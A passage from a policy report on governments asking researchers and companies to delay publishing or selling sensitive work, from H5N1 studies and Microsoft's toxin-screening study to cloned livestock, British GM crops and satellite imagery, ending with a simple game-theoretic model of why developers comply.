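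The Dutch government had more power than the American board. European Union rules required a licence to send certain technology with military uses outside the EU, including information on highly pathogenic bird flu viruses. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier would need a licence to share the details abroad, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). No European government had applied the rules to a scientific manuscript before.

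Fouchier said he would never apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. But deliberately breaking the law could have meant up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest later in April, after officials discussed the paper with scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague. The government granted the licence on 27 April.

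The licence requirement probably delayed publication by a few weeks at most, because the revised paper still had to go through peer review. The requirement was meant to keep information inside Europe, but American reviewers had already received the manuscript the previous October.

Erasmus took the government to court to establish that scientists did not need such licences. The university relied on two exceptions in the EU rules, for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that making H5N1 spread through the air was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research, and that scientists could not decide for themselves what counted as basic. It also found that the study went beyond published methods. Fouchier pointed out in CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*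 that the EU list did not name H7N9, another bird flu that had recently killed 43 people in China, so similar work on that virus would not need a licence.

An appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding who was right. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no harm for the court to remedy. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that scientists were still expected to apply, and that anyone who wanted to challenge the rule would have to sue before applying. He doubted that a researcher would dare to publish without a licence.

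Enemark argues that the government could only license full publication or forbid it. He proposes a third option, a licence to send a complete paper to a list of named researchers. This would let them use the findings to protect public health, though it would do less for the authors' careers than a journal article.

### Two papers on botulinum toxin

Alberts had dealt with a similar request in 2005, when he was president of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's journal planned to publish a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. They had modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, to work out which precautions would save the most lives. In late May, days before publication, an HHS official asked the academy not to print the paper and called it a "road map for terrorists".

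At HHS's request, the academy delayed the paper by about a month while it met with officials, then published it at the end of June. Alberts explained in an editorial that the information was already available and that the analysis could help the country defend itself. The request could not have kept the subject quiet, because Wein had already described the danger in *The New York Times*. HHS had asked politely and had no obvious power to insist, so the academy lost little by listening before making its own decision.

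In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported finding what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin in a baby with botulism. They thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. After consulting federal agencies, they published the discovery in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment was available. Unlike the H5N1 researchers, they could leave out one well-defined piece of data and still publish a useful paper.

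The reason for secrecy weakened within two years, as tests at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The sequence was also public by then. Withholding it was reasonable if the toxin was untreatable, but doing so made it harder for other laboratories to check whether that was true. These authors worked for a state government, so their caution is weak evidence of how a private laboratory would behave.

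### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The next pause followed accidents in federal laboratories in 2014. Staff had shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved viruses that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but they showed that even the government's best laboratories made mistakes. A group of scientists then called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, which argued that such research was safe and essential.

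On 17 October 2014 the White House paused funding from every federal agency for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. An agency's head could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The White House also encouraged privately funded scientists to pause such work.

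The government used the time to commission a risk-benefit analysis, hold two public symposia and ask the NSABB for recommendations. In December 2017, more than three years after the pause began, HHS adopted a process for reviewing risky proposals and ended the pause for its own grants. The pause formally continued for agencies that never set up such a process.

The pause was a condition of federal funding, so it did not bind privately funded scientists. Epstein explains that the executive branch would have needed a new law, or new regulations under an existing one, to cover their work.

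Even federally funded work could fall outside the rules, because NIH had to predict what an experiment would produce. NIH decided that a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology was not subject to the pause. As a precaution, it required the scientists to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The decision became controversial after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, although NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic.

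The process that replaced the pause reviewed only four proposals in seven years. HHS approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic viruses. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the process missed most of the relevant work.

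### Horsepox and private money

While the funding pause was in force, a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, using DNA it had ordered from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work because it wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but critics objected that the project showed how someone might recreate smallpox, which the world had eradicated.

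Evans described the result to a World Health Organization committee in 2016, after the work was done. Two leading journals rejected the paper, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its own committee on dual-use research concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. No government stopped the experiment or delayed the paper.

The project escaped the American rules for other reasons besides its private funding. It took place in Canada, and the 2014 pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS, so even an American scientist with a federal grant could have made horsepox without breaching it. But because the money was private, NIH could not have asked for changes as a condition of support. Tonix also had a commercial reason to publicise the work, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had to consider their future grants.

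### The 2025 order

The second federal pause began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

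The Chinese news article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some scientists thought suspending the tuberculosis projects went too far, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

The order set a deadline of 120 days for the new policy, but the White House released it nearly eleven months late, on 28 July 2026. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that even after its release, the suspended projects must stay on hold until agencies finish their detailed guidance and set up a new review body. The agencies had 120 days to finish the guidance, so the planned suspension was at least eighteen months long.

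The July 2026 U.S. Government policy replaces a list of regulated germs with a test of what an experiment might produce. This closes gaps like the one that left out horsepox, since the policy bans federal funding for recreating an extinct agent if the results could seriously harm society. If an experiment only might produce a banned result, the new review body must examine it before an agency can fund it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy was so vague that it could prove too loose or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an official of the American Society for Microbiology argued that the government should pay for safer laboratories and training instead of banning useful research.

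The policy also covers some private work. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its research in that field, whoever pays for it, and report dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year. An institution without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, but refusing may count against it if it later seeks a grant or contract.

The 2025 order had set a 180-day deadline for a plan to control privately funded research and a proposed law to fill any gaps. In July 2026 the government was still leaving these questions to a working group and acknowledged that it would need more legislation to stop all such research.

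### Microsoft's toxin study

The 2026 policy generally does not ban purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. Such work can still be sensitive. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous toxin or virus. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that this software often failed to recognise them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the toxins.

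Microsoft kept the finding confidential while it told the US government, DNA suppliers and the makers of the screening software. The software makers spent about ten months testing and improving their products with Microsoft's help. The team published its study in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began. By then the improved tools caught about 97 per cent of the designs that the team thought most likely to work as toxins.

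Microsoft was mainly waiting for other companies to fix their software, and government review was a secondary reason at most. The delay achieved more than the H5N1 delay because those companies could use the time to make the fixes. Microsoft also lost little by waiting, since it did not sell the toxin designs and the study improved its reputation for responsible research.

*Science* agreed to publish the paper without the most sensitive data and code, an arrangement that had proved impossible in 2012. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the withheld material. Researchers who want it must give their identity, employer and purpose, and the organisation's experts decide whether to grant access. The organisation sorts the material into tiers by risk, so an applicant may receive some of it without the most dangerous parts.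 Successful applicants must sign agreements on how they will use and protect what they receive. Microsoft contributed money to keep the system running. The organisation can release material openly if that later becomes safe.

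## Have companies held back products they were free to sell?

A company that holds back a product loses sales, and its rivals may take its customers. Microsoft did not face those losses with its toxin study, but AT&T did with its redesigned telephone encryptor. Three other industries have also held products back after a government asked: American livestock cloning, British genetically modified (GM) crops and commercial satellite imagery. The cloning and GM crop cases had nothing to do with weapons, but in both, officials wanted time to assess a product and the companies gave them years.

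### Cloned livestock

By 2001, cloning livestock looked likely to become a business. To clone a prize bull, a laboratory puts genetic material from one of its cells into an emptied egg and implants the resulting embryo in a cow, producing a calf that is almost an exact genetic copy of the bull. In July 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies to keep meat and milk from clones and their offspring out of human food and animal feed until it had assessed the risks, according to its *Risk Management Plan*. American producers agreed, according to *FDA reaches final conclusion that food from animal clones is safe*, a report from the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA).

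The companies gave up little by keeping clones out of the food supply. A clone was far more expensive than an ordinary animal, so its owner wanted it for breeding and had no reason to slaughter it young. The technology's commercial value lay in the offspring. One cloned bull could father hundreds of calves, and the farmers who raised them would expect to sell them for beef. The companies could promise not to sell clones for food, but they had much less control over whether farmers sold the offspring.

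Nobody inspected farms to check that they kept to the agreement, and meat from a clone's calf looks like any other meat. In September 2008 the FDA and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) said that food from the offspring of clones might already have reached shops, and that nobody could tell. By then the FDA had stopped asking farmers to hold the offspring back, so selling this food did not necessarily breach the agreement. Nobody knows how much, if any, was sold while the request was in force. In late 2007 the two largest American cloning companies, ViaGen and Trans Ova Genetics, announced a registry to track clones, but it came more than six years after the FDA's request and did not cover offspring.

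The FDA published a draft risk assessment in December 2006 and the final version in January 2008, after a wait of six and a half years. The agency concluded that food from cloned cattle, pigs and goats, and from the offspring of any clone, was as safe as ordinary food (FDA's *Animal Cloning*).

USDA agreed with this conclusion that the food was safe but immediately asked the companies to keep holding back the clones, though not their offspring. The pause had begun as a safety review, but USDA now wanted time to consult the food industry and arrange a "smooth and seamless transition" to market, as quoted in IDFA's *USDA Backs Findings, but Urges Companies to Continue Moratorium for Now* (2008), a notice from the dairy industry's trade association. USDA set no end date, although The Cattle Site's *US Cloned Animals Await the Future* (2008) reported that people expected the transition to take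 several months.

The Senate's version of the 2007–2008 farm bill would have delayed the FDA's final assessment and prolonged the moratorium until new studies of safety and market effects were complete. Congress dropped this provision from the final law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). USDA was therefore asking companies to continue a restriction that Congress had considered extending by law but did not.

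The companies probably feared losing buyers more than they feared the law. The FDA can act against unsafe food, but it had no evidence that this food was unsafe. Dairies and meat companies, however, could refuse to buy it. *Food From Cloned Animals*, the law firm McGuireWoods' note on the 2008 decision, says that some food companies had promised not to use milk or meat from clones. A cloning company that ignored the FDA in 2002 might have won the right to sell food that nobody would stock, and it would have annoyed the agency whose approval could reassure buyers.

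That approval did less for the industry than it might have hoped. Barbara Glenn, who spoke for the biotechnology industry's trade association, told The Cattle Site in 2008 that adoption would be slow and was "not like switching a light switch". Given what the FDA concluded, the delay seems not to have protected anyone's health, though the agency could not have known that in 2001.

### Herbicide-tolerant crops in Britain

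The British companies wanted to sell seed for crops that survive a powerful weedkiller, so that a farmer could spray the whole field and kill nearly every plant except the crop. The government was worried about wildlife, and The Independent reported at the time that the agreement had nothing to do with food safety. Intensive farming had already halved some bird populations, and environmentalists feared that the sprays would wipe out the wild plants in the fields and the insects and birds that depended on them.

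Ministers wanted companies to hold off planting GM crops commercially but doubted that they could order a delay. In February 1999, after a week of pressure from campaigners, the environment minister, Michael Meacher, said that nobody would plant the crops commercially until the government was convinced they posed no risk to wildlife. In a letter to Labour MPs, ministers admitted that a compulsory moratorium would breach European law, according to FWi's *Government delays GM crops* (1999), a report in the farming press. The government therefore needed the companies to agree, and it negotiated with the Supply Chain Initiative on Modified Agricultural Crops (SCIMAC), which represented the industry from seed companies to farmers.

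The first agreement lasted a year. Farmers planted no herbicide-tolerant GM crops commercially in 1999 under its terms, as a minister told Parliament in March (Hansard (1999)). It expired in October before the two sides had settled on a replacement. Meikle (1999) reported in the *Guardian* that companies were still seeking approvals that would let them plant well before 2002 and that campaigners accused the government of letting the companies set the pace. On 5 November Meacher announced a new agreement that extended the delay by three years. Brown (1999), also in the *Guardian*, wrote that there would be no commercial growing until at least the spring of 2003.

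The companies were not yet completely free to sell, because they still lacked some approvals. This gave the government some influence even though it could not lawfully ban the crops as a group. A company that broke with ministers over the delay would still have had to deal with officials over its remaining approvals. It would also have had to sell to farmers whose customers were nervous, since British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their products. Because SCIMAC negotiated for the whole industry, no member had to worry that a rival would plant first.

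Waiting still cost money. AgrEvo, which owned a herbicide-tolerant maize, had spent millions of pounds on the technology and expected farmers to be planting commercially before 2000. Its spokesman called the delay a financial blow.

In return, the companies got a test that might clear their products. *The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK* reports that the government and SCIMAC set up the programme together, but the scientists who ran it answered to an independent committee. The November agreement allowed 20 to 25 fields per crop each year (Hansard, 2000), or 60 to 75 over three years. It covered fodder maize and spring and winter oilseed rape, and the programme later added beet.

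The researchers divided each field in two. The farmer sowed one half with the GM crop, using the weedkiller designed for it, and the other half with an ordinary variety, controlling weeds in the usual way. Both halves had the same soil, weather and surroundings, so a consistent difference between them probably came from the crop and its weedkiller. The researchers counted weeds, weed seeds in the soil, and insects and other small animals.

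The results for the spring-sown crops appeared in a Royal Society journal in October 2003. In beet and spring oilseed rape, the GM halves had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some insects, such as butterflies. In maize, the GM halves had more weeds and more insects. The researchers attributed the differences to the weedkillers, not the genetic modification. The maize result was less favourable than it looked, because most farmers had sprayed their ordinary maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union was about to withdraw. Results for winter oilseed rape followed in 2005 and were again mostly unfavourable to the GM crop.

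In March 2004 the government said it would oppose growing the beet and rape in the way the trials had tested, but would allow the maize under certain conditions. Bayer CropScience, AgrEvo's successor, owned the maize by then. At the end of the month it gave up on the maize, saying the conditions would cause further delay and make an ageing variety uneconomic. No GM crop went into commercial production in Britain in the years that followed.

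Of all the pauses so far, this one most plausibly changed a government's decision. The trials addressed a precise question whose answer the companies could not have known beforehand. The results differed from crop to crop, which people would not have learned from a general argument about GM farming. But Bayer's maize never reached farmers, even though it passed its test. A company could reasonably conclude from this that a long voluntary wait can ruin a product even when the review goes well.

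### Satellite images of the Middle East

Satellite companies sell images that can show a bombed school to a journalist or parked aircraft to an enemy. American operators have needed a federal licence since 1992. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a licence provision called "shutter control", which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. The government has never formally used it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

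This reserve power does not cover every company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sorts satellite systems into three tiers according to who else sells similar images. A system is in Tier 1 if customers can already get much the same images from sources without an American licence, such as foreign companies. It is in Tier 2 if only other American licensees offer them, and in Tier 3 if nobody else does. The Commerce Secretary can issue a "limited-operations directive", which temporarily restricts taking or distributing images, when the Defense or State Secretary decides it is necessary. Only Tier 2 and Tier 3 licences require companies to obey these directives.

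When the Commerce Department issued these rules, it said they also prevented the government from adding conditions to a licence after granting it. So if a company has close foreign competitors, officials may have no power to order it to stop and may only be able to ask.

Planet Labs, a Californian company, runs more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf. In the first days of the war, news organisations used commercial images, many of them Planet's, to report damage to those bases. They also used the images to show that American forces had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people.

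On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CJR dates the extension to 11 March, but Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Planet told customers on Monday 9 March. The company wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied forces and civilians. It had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said that no government had required the change: "It is Planet's decision" (The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*).

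Four weeks later, on 4 April, Planet announced a much stricter policy and gave a different reason for it. It told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet said it would comply until the conflict ended, and would also withhold images taken since 9 March (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Planet said the government had cited "safety and operational security reasons" (TheWrap, *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*).

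The public evidence for the request comes almost entirely from Planet, because the Pentagon declined to comment. Vantor, a competitor formerly called Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with a request to all providers. Officials may not have needed to ask Vantor, because it was already limiting access to images of parts of the region under its own policy and had never given news outlets images of American or allied forces.

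Planet also held back less than its announcement suggested. In June its chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors that "all our core customers" still had immediate access and that the policy was aimed at publication that could endanger military operations (Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026)). Planet could therefore keep selling to its most valuable customers, while journalists, researchers and aid groups were affected most. Its revenue for the quarter ending 30 April rose 42 per cent to $94 million, according to Planet Labs' *Delivered Record Quarterly Revenue of $94 Million, up 42% YoY* (2026). The restrictions did some commercial damage, as competitors used them against Planet and at least one prospective customer questioned whether to buy.

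Refusing could have cost Planet much more. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises an opinion article in *The New York Times*, says that the US government is the largest customer of the American imagery companies. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, chose Planet, Maxar and a third company for its largest commercial imagery contracts. Defence and intelligence work was also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. No public evidence shows that an official threatened these contracts, but Planet's managers would have known how important they were without being told.

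It is doubtful whether the indefinite hold protected anyone. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company, although such evidence might well be secret. Iran had its own satellite images, and several news organisations reported that it also received images from China and targeting data from Russia. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought it reasonable to prevent Iran from using commercial images for targeting, but said a two-week delay already did that. He suspected that officials were embarrassed by what the images had revealed.

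A better argument for a longer hold is that later images show an attacker which strikes worked and which targets to hit again. But Iran was already publishing pictures of the damage. The *Washington Post* checked those pictures against older Planet images and European ones and found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

Foreign suppliers weakened the restriction further. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. Journalists turned to the French company Airbus and to Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme, which publishes its images for free.

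The United States then also asked the EU for help. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reports that the United States sent a diplomatic request on 26 May, and that the foreign ministers of all 27 member states agreed on 13 July to delay some Copernicus images by 24 hours. The EU had no American contracts to protect, and it gave up far less than Planet had.

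In early July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but in late November Militarnyi still described access as only partly restored. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use satellite images to assess harm to civilians (Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026)). Unlike the cloning and seed companies, Planet was not waiting for officials to finish a study whose findings could end the restrictions.

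*From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), a legal essay in the West Point Lieber Institute's *Articles of War*, argues that governments should not leave such decisions to companies. It proposes putting wartime restrictions into licences or formal orders. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

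More formal powers might restrain officials. According to CJR, the 2020 changes came with an assurance that the government would limit any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An informal request carries no such limit. The government obtained an indefinite hold across a whole region by asking a company that it may have had no power to order.

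## What made developers comply?

The strength of the law alone does not explain which developers wait. Planet agreed to an indefinite hold that officials may have had no power to order, while *The Progressive* fought in court even though it faced one of the strongest secrecy laws in the United States. The table applies the five opening questions to the main cases, including refusals.

| Case | Who asked | What the developer held back, and for how long | Reserve power | What ended the delay | What the delay achieved |
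|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Szilard and other physicists | Columbia's papers, a few weeks; Paris refused | None | Paris published | Almost nothing |
| Fission papers, 1940–46 | Colleagues, then the Reference Committee | At least 18 papers from one journal, some for five years | Little or none | The end of the war | Left a German error about carbon uncorrected |
| Pennsylvania bomb book, 1946–48 | War Department, then the AEC | The book, over two years; its section on bomb design, for good | None at first, then the Atomic Energy Act | The authors published without the section | Probably very little |
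| Private centrifuge work, 1961–67 | AEC | Companies' own findings, six years and then for good | Atomic Energy Act, disputed | The government stopped the work | Unclear |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Energy Department | Nothing by choice; a court blocked the article for six months | Atomic Energy Act, which officials used | A newspaper printed similar information | Very little |
| DES design rules, 1970s to about 1990 | NSA | The reasons for the design, over a decade | Export licensing | Academics rediscovered the attack | Kept some other ciphers breakable, and their users exposed |
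| Cryptography papers, 1981 to about 1991 | NSA, through the study group | Usually nothing, because journals reviewed papers at the same time | Export law, untested | The field outgrew the scheme | Probably little |
| Xerox ciphers, 1989 | NSA | One paper, until it leaked that summer | Export law, untested | A reviewer's copy reached the internet | Almost nothing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Berg's committee | Two types of experiment, seven months | Public Health Service Act, doubtful | Asilomar and NIH's interim rules | Time to write safety rules |
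| Milk-supply paper, 2005 | HHS | One paper, about a month | None obvious | The academy decided to publish | A hearing for officials, but no secrecy |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | HHS, on its board's advice | Full methods, about four and a half months for Kawaoka's paper and six for Fouchier's | None in America; a Dutch export licence | The board reversed itself | Clearer papers and new funding rules, but no lasting secrecy |
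| H5N1 experiments, 2012–13 | The researchers themselves | Experiments on spread between mammals, one year | NIH's control of grants | Some countries set conditions for the work | Time to write funding rules |
| Food from clones, 2001–08 | FDA, then USDA | Meat and milk, six and a half years, and longer for the clones themselves | Power over unsafe food, but no evidence of danger | The FDA found the food safe | Little for public health |
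| GM crops in Britain, 1999–2004 | Ministers | Commercial planting, about five years | No general ban; some approvals outstanding | Field trial results | Evidence that shaped the government's decision |
| Middle East images, 2026 | US government, by Planet's account | New images, from April and still partly in November | Licence orders that may not have covered Planet | Planet gradually restored access | Doubtful |

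### Six explanations

The histories suggest six reasons for compliance: dependence on state money, reserve powers, gatekeepers such as journals, professional norms, fear of stricter law, and direct benefit to the developer. Each fits some of the cases, but a good explanation should also fit the refusals.

Government money fits the cases fairly well as an explanation. Xerox, Planet and both H5N1 laboratories had grants or contracts to protect, while Zimmermann, who gave away his encryption program, had none. But government money played no visible part in the long waits over cloned livestock and GM crops. It also didn't guarantee compliance. The UCSF insulin team broke NIH's rules, and MIT refused to accept a duty to wait even with a grant at stake.

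The apparent legal strength of a reserve power is a poor guide to who will comply. The centrifuge companies yielded to a legal claim that government lawyers themselves doubted, so a developer's beliefs about a power may matter more than its legal validity. Fouchier's application for an export licence is the clearest evidence that legal penalties can work, because he applied under protest after saying he never would. He probably applied because he risked prison or a large fine, although officials had also discussed the paper with scientists in the meantime. But the physicists of 1940 and the biologists of 1974 faced no such penalty.

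Gatekeepers such as journal editors can hold back a rival's paper as well as the author's, which officials often cannot do. This works only if the gatekeepers control every outlet. The editor of the *Physical Review* supported Szilard's plan in 1939, but the French group published in *Nature*. By 1989 anyone could post a paper on the internet. Companies face a different kind of gatekeeper. Dairies could refuse milk from clones, and supermarkets could refuse GM ingredients.

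Professional norms favored openness in some cases and restraint in others. Joliot's belief in open science led him to publish, while Berg's committee thought that responsible scientists should wait. Norms can also change quickly. In 1940, Lawrence accepted censorship that he said he would have opposed six months earlier, which suggests that his view of proper conduct depended on the war.

Fear of stricter law can explain only some of the compliance. Congress began considering bills on recombinant DNA more than two years after the Berg letter, so those bills help to explain why people followed the later guidelines but not why they paused in 1974. British ministers had privately admitted that a compulsory moratorium on GM crops would breach European law. The prospect of a new law made Zimmermann release his program sooner. The threat of a law can backfire like this if the developer can finish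 before the law takes effect and nobody can recall the product afterwards.

Developers got direct benefits in most of the long commercial waits. IBM got technical advice and a federal standard, the seed companies got a trial that might clear their crops, and the cloning companies got a safety assessment that might reassure buyers. Scientists got smaller benefits, such as an official date for a discovery. But officials did not always deliver. Groves never provided the letter requested for the Pennsylvania book.

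What rivals were doing separates several successes from the failures, but none of the six explanations directly covers it. Physicists in 1940, biologists in 1974 and flu researchers in 2012 could wait without expecting a competitor to overtake them, while the French in 1939 and the insulin team in 1977 expected to be overtaken if they waited.

### One developer's choice

A simple model puts these reasons on one scale. A developer complies when

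C < pL + B + wH

C is the cost of the delay to the developer. L is what the developer would lose if officials punished a refusal, and p is the developer's estimate of the chance that they would, so pL is the expected penalty. B is the value of any benefits the developer would receive for waiting. H is the harm to other people that the delay would prevent, and w is the share of that harm that the developer counts as its own loss. For a developer that cares only about profit, w is zero except for harm that would hurt the business.

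State money can raise L if officials might take it away, or B if they might offer more. Reserve powers and fear of stricter law raise pL. Norms mostly raise w, although a scientist who expects colleagues to shun anyone who publishes also faces a penalty. Gatekeepers lower C by holding rivals back.

In a hypothetical case, the Defense Department asks a firm that can spot submarines in satellite pictures to wait sixty days. The sixty-day figure is invented.

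- The delay would cost the firm $400,000 in sales.
- The firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a refusal would cost it $2 million in foreign business, an expected penalty of $200,000.
- Naval experts offer to test the software for free, which is worth $100,000.
- The delay would prevent $4 million of expected harm to other people, and the firm counts 5 per cent of this, or $200,000, as its own.

The reasons to wait add up to $500,000, which is more than $400,000, so the firm agrees. If its lawyer then points out that the export rules exempt much published material, and the firm cuts its estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 4, the expected penalty falls to $80,000 and the total to $380,000. The firm now refuses, even though the danger has not changed.

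The length of the request also matters. A firm that loses sales at the same rate would lose $1 million over 150 days, so it would refuse a request to wait that long. But it might agree to sixty days and then accept three extensions of thirty days each. Each extension costs $200,000, and if refusing still carries an expected penalty of $200,000, even a small benefit or a little concern for others is enough to make the firm agree. It then waits the full 150 days. Something like this may have happened to the centrifuge companies, which accepted one set of terms after another until they could no longer use their findings.

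### Adding a rival

Now suppose that two identical firms have the method and officials ask both to wait. A firm that waits alone loses customers to its rival and prevents no harm, because the rival's product causes the harm anyway.

The tables use the same invented numbers. Each figure is a gain or loss in thousands of dollars, compared with what happens if both firms sell on schedule and officials ask for nothing. If both wait, each loses $400,000 in sales but gains $100,000 in benefits and avoids $200,000 in harm, for a net loss of $100,000. If both sell, each faces the expected penalty of $200,000.

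In the first market, customers rarely switch suppliers, so a firm that sells alone takes only $50,000 of business from the other.

| Customers rarely switch | Firm B waits | Firm B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A: −100, B: −100 | A: −350, B: −150 |
| **Firm A sells** | A: −150, B: −350 | A: −200, B: −200 |

If A expects B to wait, A does better by waiting too, because it loses $100,000 instead of $150,000. If A expects B to sell, A does better by selling. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The request succeeds only if each firm is fairly confident that the other will wait.

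In the second market, the first seller wins a large contract, so selling alone takes $300,000 from the other firm.

| First seller wins a contract | Firm B waits | Firm B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A: −100, B: −100 | A: −600, B: +100 |
| **Firm A sells** | A: +100, B: −600 | A: −200, B: −200 |

Here A and B each do better by selling, whatever the other does, so both sell and each loses $200,000. Each would have lost only $100,000 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait does not help unless someone can enforce it, because each firm gains by breaking it.

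A stronger reserve power could make the request succeed. If each firm believed it had more than a 20 per cent chance of losing its $2 million of foreign business, neither would want to sell while the other waited. Above 30 per cent, each would wait even if the other sold. Officials could also offer larger benefits or find a gatekeeper who can stop both firms.

Scharpf and Mohr (1994) similarly argue in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* that when people's interests coincide, coordination is easy once one party has visibly moved, because the others can follow. In a prisoner's dilemma with many parties, they argue, separate choices can leave everyone worse off than before. A public commitment by leading developers is therefore most useful in an assurance game, where each developer is willing to stop if the others do. The Berg letter and the flu researchers' joint statement both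 gave competitors a reason to expect that others would stop too. In Britain, SCIMAC gave seed companies the same assurance by negotiating for the whole industry.

The French physicists' refusal to withhold publication in 1939 could be read as a move in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A news agency's mistake had led them to think the Americans were already publishing, and in an assurance game that belief alone would justify refusing. But they also feared losing money for nuclear power to whoever published first, which seems more like a prisoner's dilemma. Weart's suggestion that a letter from a more senior physicist would have been more persuasive makes most sense in an assurance game.

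### Self-regulation under threat of law

Political scientists and economists have studied the similar question of why companies restrain themselves when no law requires it. One influential answer is the "shadow of hierarchy", an idea the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf helped develop. Hierarchy here means a government's ability to impose a decision. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) explains that companies have more reason to cooperate voluntarily when the government could otherwise force them. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl) adds that a company's response depends on how likely legislators are to carry out the threat, the p in the model above.

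Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that the threat of legislation prompted companies in the European paper and PVC plastics industries to regulate themselves. Some threat, even a weak one, had to remain while the companies carried out their promises, because monitoring by campaign groups was not enough.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why a company might act before any law passes. Consumers who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pollution law would be worth $10 million to them and a campaign would cost $4 million. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth slightly more than $6 million to consumers, the law would add less than $4 million, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile and the companies avoid the rest of what the law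 would have required. The paper also examines releases of toxic chemicals. It treats growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and finds that companies responded by cutting their releases.

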